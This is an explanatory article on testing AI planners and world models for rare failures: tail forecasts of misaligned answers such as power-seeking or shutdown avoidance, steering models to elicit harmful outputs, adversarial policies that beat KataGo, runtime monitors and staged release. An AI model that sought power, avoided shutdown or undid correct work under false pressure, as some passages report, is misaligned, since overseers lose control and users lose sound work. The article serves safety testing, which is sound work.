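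The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 job descriptions, such as sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing that answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no job description in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The forecast was less accurate after a clean test, which is when a developer would most need it.

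### Measuring rare outputs more cheaply

Testing for one specific answer is a poor way to measure harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Repeated sampling can measure the probability of any harmful answer, but it takes about 10,000 samples to see a one-in-10,000 event once. In April 2026, Angell and colleagues published a way to estimate such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

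They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They then sample answers x from the unsafe version, and count each harmful one with the weight

p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of that answer under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe one. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This technique is importance sampling. With it, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and an error by the automatic judge of harm carries over into the estimate.

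They used the estimates to forecast the worst case on new queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a probability of harm of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

The forecasts were close to the true values on a set of 7,725 reworded questions, split at random into 30% for the test and 70% for the deployment. This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves, because the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test and a random split puts rewordings of the same question on both sides.

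### When the forecast stops applying

For a planner, a task with a particular start and goal corresponds to a query, and the share of random seeds with which the planner chooses an adversarial plan for that task corresponds to the elicitation probability. Neither group of researchers tested a planner, and measuring this share would take a lot of work, because the developer has to execute the plans to see which ones fail. A planner with no randomness always returns the same plan for a task, so the share is either 0 or 1. A test without failures then contains only zeros, which leaves no tail to extrapolate.

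Even where the developer can measure it, the forecast depends on three assumptions. The elicitation probabilities in deployment must come from the same distribution as those in the test. The queries must be non-adaptive, meaning nobody chooses a query based on earlier answers. The tail must also be smooth, so that the line through the ten highest scores continues beyond them. Running more copies satisfies these assumptions if the copies work separately on the tested mix of tasks. The other four changes can violate them.

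| Change after release | What breaks |
|---|---|
| Larger search budget | Same distribution, because the chance of an adversarial plan changes for each task |
| Longer horizon | Same distribution, and also the smooth tail if plans reach places with errors of their own |
| Continued learning | Same distribution, and non-adaptive queries if what the system learns from one run affects the next |
| New tasks and users | Same distribution, and non-adaptive queries if users change their requests after seeing the answers |

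A larger budget affects the forecast's reliability least when the planner uses best-of-N sampling, because the developer can multiply the forecast probabilities by k for a budget k times as large and still have a cautious estimate. No such correction exists for a new task. Sharing results between copies also breaks the assumption that the search is non-adaptive, because what one copy finds changes what the others try.

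Jones and colleagues deliberately studied only changes in the number of queries. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but note that attackers adapt and that users take models into new settings. They suggest refitting the line with queries from deployment as they arrive, so that the forecast depends less on the original test. Their largest deployment had 500,000 simulated queries, so the experiments do not show whether the line stays straight up to the billions that popular models receive.

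A smooth tail is the hardest of these assumptions to check, because the evidence against it may not appear in the test. Suppose the robot's world model always misreads one type of label, found on one parcel in 100,000, but never makes this error on ordinary labels. A test of 1,000 parcels has a 99% chance of including none of the misread type. The ten highest scores would then come from other, milder faults, and a line through them could predict a safe deployment at any size, even though a fleet handling a million parcels a day would misread about ten of them.

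## Can a test reach further than the deployed planner?

A developer who suspects that one type of label confuses the robot can print the label and hold it in front of the camera instead of waiting for it to turn up among 100,000 parcels. A self-test finds only the errors that the planner's own choices lead to, but a developer can also search deliberately and may find errors that the deployed planner would take years to reach. The main limit on such a search is how much work it takes to confirm, outside the world model, that a suspected error is real.

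### Advantages of a deliberate search

A planner would keep the cart away from a wall that existed only in its world model. A tester can instead score plans by the model's error, so it would drive the cart at that wall to find the largest gap between predicted and real positions.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes several ways to aim such a search. It tests networks that generate the moves of a board game and may have learned the rules implicitly. An attacker plays legal moves and tries to make the network reply with an illegal one. One attack picks the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another picks the moves to which the network gives the lowest probability, which leads to unfamiliar positions but does not aim at errors directly.

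Another attack in the same paper uses a probe, a small model trained to read the board position from the network's internal activity. The attacker uses the probe to find where the network's representation of the board differs most from the real board, then steers the game there. A tester with full access can also use gradients to find which change to a state or an action makes the error grow fastest, instead of trying changes one by one.

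Aiming may help more in larger problems. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) measures how much poker agents trained by playing against themselves lose when an attacker removes some of their available actions. The attacker's advantage over random removal was 2.2-fold in a version of the game with 50 states and 4.8-fold in one with 5,531.

In a simulator, the tester can also choose where to start, for example by placing the robot at the top of a staircase beyond the planner's horizon. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used sampled starting positions to test agents that combine Monte Carlo tree search with a network trained by self-play. Such an agent can do very well from the standard opening position and still miss the best move. The standard version fell far short of perfect play when compared with exact solutions of the games.

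Comparing each predicted state with a trusted simulator also reveals errors in plans that succeed. A robot may reach its shelf even though the model was wrong about three of the 25 steps. A test that records only success or failure would miss all three errors.

### The cost of confirming an error

A planner can compare thousands of plans inside the world model without moving the robot. A tester can do the same, but Tian and colleagues found that the model's scores hardly distinguish adversarial plans from working ones. To confirm an error, the tester has to carry out the plan in the real world or in a better simulator.

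Suppose simulating one candidate plan in the world model costs a thousandth of a cent, and carrying out one plan on a supervised robot costs $5. The deployed planner compares 9,000 candidates per decision.

| Test | Candidates simulated | Plans carried out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions at the deployed budget | 9 million | 1,000 | $5,090 |
| 1,000 decisions at ten times that budget | 90 million | 1,000 | $5,900 |
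| 10,000 decisions at the deployed budget | 90 million | 10,000 | $50,900 |
| Every candidate for one decision | 9,000 | 9,000 | $45,000 |

Searching ten times as hard on each decision adds only 16% to the cost of the test, because the developer still carries out one plan per decision. The developer can therefore afford to far exceed the deployed search budget. Matching the number of decisions in deployment is much harder. A fleet that makes 100,000 deliveries a day carries out 100,000 plans, which its customers pay for. Carrying out that many in a test would cost the developer $500,000.

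If a simulator could carry out a plan for one cent, the first test would cost $100 instead of $5,090. The developer could then check many more plans, but would not find errors that the simulator shares with the world model.

### The Beacon game

Aguilar Martín built the game Beacon to show how a directed test can find an error that a much larger random test misses. Each of the two players has a type, 0 or 1, that the other can't see. They take turns until each has made eight moves. On every move, one of two actions is safe and the other loses at once. The safe action depends on the player's type and on how many moves that player has made. A competent player always survives, but two players who move at random both survive in only one of 65,536 games on average.

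A single safe move is enough to identify the type of the player who made it. In the final round each player guesses the other's type, and the game is a draw if both are right. Aguilar Martín wrote a faulty world model that infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round and then reverses it. A planner with this model lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the correct one. When both planners had the correct model, they drew all 1,200 games.

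The faulty model nevertheless passed a test of 2,000 random games, with no mismatches in 8,156 checks. A random test of that size has a 97% chance of never reaching the final round. A test would need about 196,000 random games to have a 95% chance of reaching it.

Replacing just one of those games with a trusted planner's game exposed the error, producing four mismatches in 8,190 checks. The faulty model did not influence the moves in that game, so its error could not cause the test to avoid the cases it got wrong.

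Another test searched the tree of possible games without a planner, always expanding the deepest unfinished position first. At each position, it compared the model's inferences with the correct ones. It reached the final round and found the error after 17 positions and 34 checks.

The direction of the search mattered far more than its volume here, but Beacon is a tiny game that Aguilar Martín designed for this purpose. Every unsafe move ends the game, so the search had only one branch to follow. In most games many branches continue, and the number of positions can grow exponentially with depth. With two continuing moves at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion possible games. A search that stops before covering them all can show that a model is wrong, but not that it is correct.

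The single planner game has a similar limit. It exposed the error, but if it had shown no mismatch, it would not have given a useful bound on how often a planner meets errors. With one clean run, the ln(1/δ)/N formula gives a 95% bound above 100%.

### Looking for likely failures

When a tester cannot search everything, it makes sense to start with the most likely failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso et al., 2020) distinguishes falsification from two other tasks. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable failure, given a probability model of the disturbances the system may face. Failure probability estimation works out how often the system will fail.

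Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failures. As *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) explains, it treats the test itself as a decision problem and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to solve it. At each step the tester chooses a disturbance x, such as a wheel slip or a person stepping into the aisle. If the disturbances are independent, the aim is to find the sequence with the highest probability

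p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_T)

among all sequences that make the system fail.

Suppose a wheel slips on 1% of steps and a person steps into the aisle on 0.1% of them. The robot might hit a shelf after five slips in a row, which has a probability of one in 10 billion. It might also hit a person who steps out just as a wheel slips, which has a probability of one in 100,000. Plain falsification could stop at either failure, whereas adaptive stress testing favours the collision with the person, which is more likely. This ranking depends on the probabilities the developer supplies. If people step into the aisles more often after release, the most likely failure may change.

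The 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles also lists Monte Carlo tree search and the cross-entropy method among the tools for falsification, so a tester can reuse the planner's search algorithm with a different score. These black-box methods need only the system's inputs and outputs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) contrasts them with white-box methods, which use a system's internals to prove that it is safe. Black-box methods apply to more kinds of system, including those with neural networks. The 2023 paper's own method mainly estimates the failure probability, and finds individual failures and the most likely one in the process. Corso and colleagues name scale as a major challenge for all three tasks and describe ways to split a large problem into smaller ones.

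### Retraining on the planner's failures

Once a test has found errors, the developer can use them to repair the world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this before release. The paper's main planner starts with a random sequence of actions and uses gradients to improve it step by step. The world model is DINO-WM, and all the tasks are simulated.

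In one method, the planner finds a plan between a start and a goal taken from a recorded run. The developer then carries out the plan in the simulator, retrains the model on the result, and repeats the process.

The other method does not run the planner. It takes a recorded state z, action a and next state z′, and looks for small changes δ to the state and action that make the model's prediction as wrong as possible. It then trains the model f to predict the recorded next state despite those changes, by minimising the average of

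max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

where the maximum covers all changes up to a fixed size.

These adversarial perturbations need no new simulator runs to confirm them, but the method assumes that a slightly different state and action lead to nearly the same result. This assumption is reasonable on an open floor but not at the edge of a staircase, where a few centimetres can determine whether the robot falls.

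The table shows how often the gradient-based planner succeeded when it could replan, over 50 trials for each figure.

| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's plans | Retrained on adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |

Retraining on the planner's plans improved planning on only one task, although it improved the model's predictions elsewhere. On Push-T, the original model made larger errors on the planner's plans than on the expert recordings, and both methods removed this difference. But success stayed at 76% after retraining on the planner's plans, so better predictions on those plans do not always lead to better planning.

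Parthasarathy and colleagues used 500 simulator runs for this retraining on PointMaze, 1,920 on Wall and 6,000 on Push-T. The cross-entropy planner in the same study compares 9,000 candidates to make a single plan. Even with a simulator, the researchers corrected fewer plans across all three tasks than that planner compares to make one.

A repaired model needs a new test because retraining, like learning after release, can make correct predictions wrong. A repair for one planner can also make another less successful. On PointMaze, retraining on the gradient-based planner's plans lowered the cross-entropy method's success rate with single plans from 90% to 62%. On Push-T, the same kind of retraining raised it from 78% to 90%. A developer who retested only the gradient-based planner with replanning would have seen an improvement on PointMaze and no change on Push-T.

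### Adversaries against Go programs

The longest record of repeated attack and repair comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. It chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The rules are built into the program, so it predicts exactly what each move does to the board, and its errors come from the network's assessment of positions.

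Self-play resembles a very long self-test in which the program also learns from its losses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that self-play had left serious flaws in the Go program KataGo. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could query KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. The adversary's search used that network to predict KataGo's replies, so the adversary learned which moves would lead KataGo into a mistake.

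Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. They then blocked this trick and trained a new adversary against the repaired program. The new adversary exploited a different flaw, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a large group of stones arranged in a ring.

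This cyclic attack won 95.7% of games against the repaired version of KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than it needs to beat the best humans. It still won 72% against the original version when KataGo examined 10 million. The adversary, which lost even to amateurs, examined only 600 positions per move and trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computation.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an article on later work, KataGo's developer explained that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets too few examples to learn how to handle them. The developer added that such groups have an enormous number of variations, and that an adversary that finds one or two flaws tends to exploit those without finding the rest.

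The developer was already starting a small share of self-play games from positions with these groups. According to *Go has been un-solved*, the network's predictions for many such positions changed dramatically within two months. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board* reports that it won 27% when the network searched 65,536. The developer added positions from the new attacks to the training. Another adversary then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network when that network searched 65,536 positions per move.

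Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one trained against it still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the flaw either. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

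Later research found similar weaknesses in other games. Tseng and colleagues had suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods made agents harder to exploit, but a trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against agents from every method tested. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent earned a reward of 240 with copies of itself, but 4.6 with an adversary that exploited its habit of moving clockwise around others.

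Ordinary playing strength is a poor guide to this kind of weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found a 28-point difference between closely matched agents in a digital card game when each faced an opponent trained to beat it, although it ran only one such attack per agent. KataGo volunteers released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but the project rates its networks by their games against each other, so a higher rating does not show that the cyclic flaw is gone.

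In all these games, an opponent chooses moves that lead towards the flaw. A warehouse robot usually has no such opponent, so it may never encounter an equally serious flaw. However, its own planner can lead it towards the flaw if the flaw makes a bad plan look good.

### Is it enough to find errors?

A test can find errors without resembling the search used in deployment. An error is real however the tester found it, and one can be enough to reject a model. In Beacon, the search through possible games did not imitate any planner. A developer also cannot match every later search, because nobody knows in advance which budgets, horizons and tasks the system will have. A test that covers every state the system can reach, as Aguilar Martín's check of tic-tac-toe did, does not need to match the later search.

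This argument is strong when the test finds an error, but weaker when it finds none. If the planner completes a thousand runs without an error, that supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate in similar runs. No such bound follows when a directed search fails a thousand times to find an error, because each attempt depends on earlier ones and may not resemble what the planner will do. Those failures show only that this search found no error with this amount of effort.

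Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the Go program that had gone through nine rounds of repair. It won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but its training stalled at a 4% win rate when the program searched 4,096. The adversary from the ninth round won 42% of games even when the program searched 16 times as many positions as that. A developer who tested only the fresh adversary might have wrongly concluded that more search made the program nearly safe.

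A directed search can also find too many errors. A learned world model is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so the developer has to decide which errors to repair first. An error at a loading ramp is urgent if the planner will soon send robots there, but it can wait if no task or plan leads there. To decide, the developer needs to know how the planner will be used after deployment, and the directed search was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

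The developer can divide the test between the two purposes. Of 2,000 runs, the developer could use 1,000 to test the planner at its deployed settings and the rest to look for errors by any means, including larger budgets, longer plans and unusual starting states. If the first 1,000 produce no errors, they still support the 0.3% bound for similar runs in deployment.

The developer can measure how well the directed search finds errors by planting known ones in copies of the world model, much as Aguilar Martín did by reversing the inference in Beacon. If the search finds 95 of 100 planted errors, a clean result on the real model is stronger evidence than if it finds 20. This detection rate applies only to errors like the planted ones. A developer who planted missing walls and wet floors would still not know whether the search could find a misread label.

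## Can the deployed planner be kept within the tested range?

A developer who cannot test everything the planner might later do can restrict it to what the test covered. After 1,000 clean runs, the developer of the warehouse robot could claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of runs encounter an error in the world model. The claim would hold only while the planner compares 9,000 candidates in 30 rounds per decision, plans 25 steps ahead, handles the kinds of delivery in the test, uses the same version of the world model, and stays within a stated number of runs.

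### A limit for each change

| Change after release | Limit | What it preserves from the test | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger search budget | A maximum number of candidates and rounds, not a time limit | How the planner chooses a plan for a given task | Better plans that a longer search would find |
| Longer horizon | The tested plan length, steps between observations and task length | The places a plan can reach, and the number of steps over which errors add up | Distant goals, unless someone splits them into shorter tasks |
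| Continued learning | Fixed weights, memories and tools until the next test | The tested pair of world model and planner | Known errors stay uncorrected for longer |
| New tasks and users | A list of accepted tasks, with a maximum share for each | A known limit on the reach ratio | Refused requests, or people to handle them |
| More copies | A maximum number of runs, and no exchange of plans between copies | Separate searches, and a small expected number of failures | Slower growth, and no shared warnings |

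A limit can allow a change after testing if the developer knows how the change affects the reach ratio C. If no kind of delivery is more than twice as common in deployment as in the test, C is at most 2, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. If the planner uses best-of-N sampling and the operator may also triple the number of candidates, C is at most 6 and the bound is 1.8%. A limit cannot allow a longer horizon in this way if the longer horizon lets the planner reach places it did not reach in the test.

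The limit on runs can be very strict. At a failure rate of 0.3%, an operator who wants to expect at most one failure can allow only 333 runs after release, a third as many as in the test. If failures only dent boxes, the operator might accept 30 of them and allow 10,000 runs.

The warehouse can change even if the system is frozen. If the owner lays a smoother floor, a world model that predicted braking distances correctly will become wrong, and the robot cannot adapt because it is not allowed to learn. A list of accepted tasks has a similar weakness, since the software has to recognise when a request is not on the list.

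### Limiting how strongly the planner selects

A developer can limit how strongly the planner favours the candidates with the best scores, instead of limiting the number of candidates. Wachi and colleagues prove that the failure rate then has an upper bound that does not depend on N.

Let κ be the share of unsafe plans among those that pass the safety filter. A planner that picks one of these plans at random fails at the rate κ. Now let ρ(y) be the probability of plan y under this random choice, and π(y) its probability under the planner's actual choice. The chi-squared divergence between the two is

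χ² = Σ π(y)² / ρ(y) − 1.

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the planner concentrates on fewer plans. The bound is

| P(unsafe) − κ | ≤ √( χ² · κ(1 − κ) ).

In the simulation that Wachi and colleagues used to show best-of-N failing, κ is 2.5%. If χ² is at most 4, the square root is about 31.2%, so the failure rate is at most 33.7% for any number of candidates. Ordinary best-of-N has no such fixed limit because its χ² grows to about half the number of accepted candidates. With κ at 2.5%, its bound reaches 100% at about 80 accepted candidates.

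To keep χ² small, Wachi and colleagues clip the predicted rewards to a fixed range, give each accepted candidate a weight that rises with its clipped reward, and draw one candidate at random according to the weights. A setting β controls how even the weights are, and it guarantees that

χ² ≤ range / β.

In the simulation, the range was 4 and β was 1. The failure rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every budget up to 8,192 candidates. At 8,192, best-of-N failed almost every time. The average true reward stayed near 0.79, close to the 0.8 from a safe plan, so the limit reduced the reward very little. Lowering β to 0.02 made the selection much more aggressive, and the failure rate at 8,192 candidates rose to 15.2%.

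The ceiling of 33.7% is far above these results, but the proof also gives a tighter one. Under this method, no accepted plan becomes more than 1 + range/β times as likely as under random choice. This factor, which works like a reach ratio measured from random choice, is 5 in the simulation, so the failure rate cannot exceed 5κ, or 12.5%. If a developer carried out 1,000 plans drawn at random from the accepted ones and none were unsafe, κ would be at most 0.3%. The deployed planner's failure rate would then be at most 1.5% on the same tasks, however many candidates it considers.

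The method limits the amplification of errors but does not remove errors the filter has already let through. Even when χ² is zero, the planner fails at rate κ. Weaker selection also makes less use of an accurate score. With 256 candidates per method and the reward model that ranked safe answers well, Wachi and colleagues' language model returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time under this method and 6.8% under best-of-N.

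The bound on P(unsafe) holds for any way of choosing among accepted plans, including the cross-entropy method. But a developer would have to show that χ² stays small, and the cross-entropy method works by shifting its sampling distribution away from the one it started with.

### What less search costs

Two papers from late 2026 reduced the search in simulated tasks to save computation. They measured task completion, not safety, so a robot that ran out of time and one that hit something would both count as failures.

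*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) presents SufficientPlan, a procedure that looks for a smaller planning budget with nearly the same success rate. It runs the planner on the same episodes at the full budget and at a smaller one, then counts the episodes solved at only one of the two budgets. From these counts it estimates the probability that the smaller budget lowers the success rate by at most two percentage points. It accepts the smaller budget if that probability reaches 95%, rejects it if the probability of a larger drop reaches 95%, and otherwise runs more episodes, up to 100. If it cannot accept a budget, it tries the next larger one.

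Across 16 combinations of world model and task, the chosen budgets averaged 30.0% of the full budget. On separate episodes, 14 of the 16 combinations lost no more than two points. The table shows four examples.

| World model and task | Share of full budget | Success at full budget | Success at chosen budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTACT, moving a cube | 3.3% | 98% | 100% |
| LeWorldModel, moving a cube | 13.3% | 71% | 74% |
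| LeWorldModel, reaching a target with a two-dimensional arm | 80.0% | 82% | 82% |
| Fast-LeWM, Push-T | 26.7% | 95% | 89% |

A cap that suits one task can therefore harm another. With LeWorldModel, the target-reaching task needed most of the full budget, while success on Push-T fell by six points with Fast-LeWM and three with another model. Removing the search lowered success more. INTACT includes a network that proposes actions directly, and on Push-T these actions succeeded in 83% of episodes without search and 96% with the full search. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which a wider search greatly improved success on Push-T.

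A smaller budget also needs its own self-test. On the same 100 Push-T episodes, INTACT succeeded 96% of the time with either 2,400 or 9,000 candidates. But the planner's first actions differed in every episode, and at each budget it solved two episodes that it failed at the other. A clean test at 9,000 candidates would therefore not have covered the plans chosen at 2,400.

The procedure can also accept a budget too soon. In two Push-T runs, it stopped after 20 episodes because the estimated probability had reached 95.6%. When the researchers included all 100 episodes, the probability fell to 51.0% in one run and 79.9% in the other.

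*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reduces search by training a network on recorded runs to propose action sequences for a given state and goal. The world model predicts the result of each proposal, and the planner picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Before choosing, the planner can improve each proposal with a few gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original. Like Tian and colleagues' round-trip check, this method leaves the world model unchanged.

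The main test was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The planner works at three levels, from distant subgoals down to single movements.

| Planner | Success | Trillions of operations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Long search of up to 90 gradient steps | 67.6% | 131 |
| One learned proposal, no comparison | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Best of 100 to 200 proposals per level | 78.7% | 1.62 |
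| Best of 25 to 100 proposals per level, after five gradient steps | 89.1% | 5.11 |

To find out why the long search did worse, the researchers carried out its plans from 720 saved states. The real distance from the subgoal, measured in the model's internal representation, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten gradient steps and was 23.4 after 90, while the predicted distance kept falling. The world model picked the best of eight plans from the long search 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and the best of eight learned proposals 22% of the time.

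A little search helped on AntMaze, but even five steps may be too many on other tasks. On a cube task with a two-level planner, a single learned proposal succeeded in every episode, while the version with five gradient steps succeeded in 92%. CriticJEPA also adds a learned component that the developer has to test. Because CriticJEPA still picks the proposal with the best predicted score, Wachi and colleagues' ceiling does not apply as the number of proposals grows.

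### Checks while the robot works

Limits do not remove rare errors that lie within the tested range. The operator can catch some of these by comparing the world model's predictions with the robot's observations, and can stop the plan when the two diverge.

*AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2026) uses such a check to save computation. The robot follows its plan while the observed states stay close to the predicted ones, and replans when the gap passes a threshold. The threshold is stricter where a small movement has a large effect, such as near the hinge of a door. A real robot arm succeeded in 36 of 50 trials with this check and 34 of 50 when it replanned at every step, and the check cut queries to the world model by more than 80%. In simulation, noisy or blurred images triggered needless replanning. Averaging the gap over more than 15 steps made the check slow to react, while averaging over five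 or fewer made it erratic.

Replanning is not always enough, as the cart with the missing wall showed. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot planner that attaches expected outcomes to each skill in a plan. If two glued blocks are expected to rise together but separate, the planner stops the sequence by default. The agent can then change the plan, gather more information or edit the program that serves as its world model.

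The comparison has to use real observations, because a world model that checks its own plans can repeat the error that made a bad plan look good. A separate checker can reduce this risk. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one that uses a separately trained world model with fixed weights. Two models trained on similar data may still share an error.

The total gap between prediction and observation can also be small when one important part of the prediction is wrong. In a simulated task, *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to a variable that affected which goal the model treated as active. The agent walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes and ran out of time in eight, but the total prediction error did not indicate which episodes would fail. For the warehouse robot, a check that averages over a whole camera image could miss a person's foot at the edge of the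 aisle.

### Errors that checks catch too late

Comparing predictions with reality can only detect an error after a prediction has failed. If the model leaves out a staircase, the first large gap between the two may appear when the robot is already falling. On a flat floor, suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 0.2 seconds to notice a problem and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels another 1.4 metres before stopping, and would travel further on a wet floor.

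*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measured when monitors raised alarms as robot policies failed. These policies choose actions directly from images and instructions. One existing monitor raised the alarm after the failure had begun in three of four settings, with an average delay of 27% of the run in one of them. The paper's own monitor raised it slightly before the failure began in all four.

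An early alarm helps only if the robot can still do something useful. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the simulator's state at regular points and restarted the robot many times from each one. In 14 of 66 failed runs, carrying on from at least one saved point had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot could let go of the object and pull back, raised this to 34 runs. In the other 32, no alarm at a saved point would have given the robot an even chance with either response.

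False alarms are also a problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping the robot and restarting the task at every alarm. Even if the detector caught every failure, the extra restarts would take more time than it saved once false alarms interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. But every failure in their experiment was a timeout, so stopping early could save only time. An operator would accept many more false alarms to prevent a collision.

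Some systems prepare the response in advance. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot with a fast detector for unusual situations and a slower model that chooses a fallback. While the slower model is running, the controller limits the robot to movements that keep the fallback possible. The robot reached a recovery area in every test scenario, far more often than one whose planner did not account for the delay.

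No fallback can repair an irreversible error. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action also restricts every later correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for a language-model agent to undo an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message does not meet the last requirement, because people may already have read it.

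In their draft list of 536 tools for such agents, 115 are in the least reversible class. The true number may be higher, because when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class.

The system therefore needs a check before it takes an irreversible action. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested one on language-model agents that often undid correct work when a user falsely accused them of a mistake. The check blocked destructive actions until the agent pointed to new evidence or the user confirmed the request again, and it cut the damage from over-correction by about 72%. Such checks also interrupt people. In recordings without an attack, the check that Waghmare and Sufi studied would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per session.

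A planner cannot reliably use its own world model to decide which actions need approval. If the model leaves out the staircase, it will predict that the robot can drive back. The warning has to come from another source, such as a map that people have checked or a sensor that detects the edge.

### Retesting and staged release

After an update, the developer has to repeat the test unless there is a known limit on what the update changed. At the earlier figure of $5,090 for 1,000 supervised runs, retesting after every weekly update costs about $265,000 a year. Monthly updates would cut this to about $61,000, but known errors would go uncorrected for longer. The limits need review too. Li and colleagues say their chosen budgets may need recalibration when the model, environment or goals change substantially.

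A staged release starts with a few copies and adds more while no failure appears. As long as the settings and tasks stay the same and the operator can detect failures, runs after release also count as tests. After N runs without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/N, so the next N/3 runs should include at most one failure on average.

| Clean runs so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs in the next stage |
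|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 333 |
| 1,333 | 0.23% | 444 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,333 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 333,333 |

Getting from 1,000 clean runs to a million takes about 24 stages. The 95% confidence holds for all of them together, because the bound is wrong only if the robots complete about 3/μ runs without a failure, where μ is the true failure rate, and the chance of that is about 5%.

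To collect this evidence, the operator has to record more than whether each task succeeded. Liu and colleagues' survey of world-model security recommends logging the predicted outcome, the safety decision and the real outcome together. The operator can then count how often plans the model predicted to be safe turned out to be unsafe.

The same procedure can widen the other limits. To move from 25-step to 40-step plans, an operator can first allow the longer plans on a few robots, with a new count starting at zero. Raising the budget in the same stage would make it harder to tell which change had caused a failure. A limited release can also reveal failures that earlier tests missed, as OpenAI found when it gave some of its staff access to a long-running model.

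In the first stages, the upper bound is still high, and a single failure may be serious. Starting with ten robots instead of 10,000 puts fewer people near a faulty one, but a robot that falls down the stairs is just as harmful to the person below. The operator needs a barrier at the top of the stairs before the first robot starts work.
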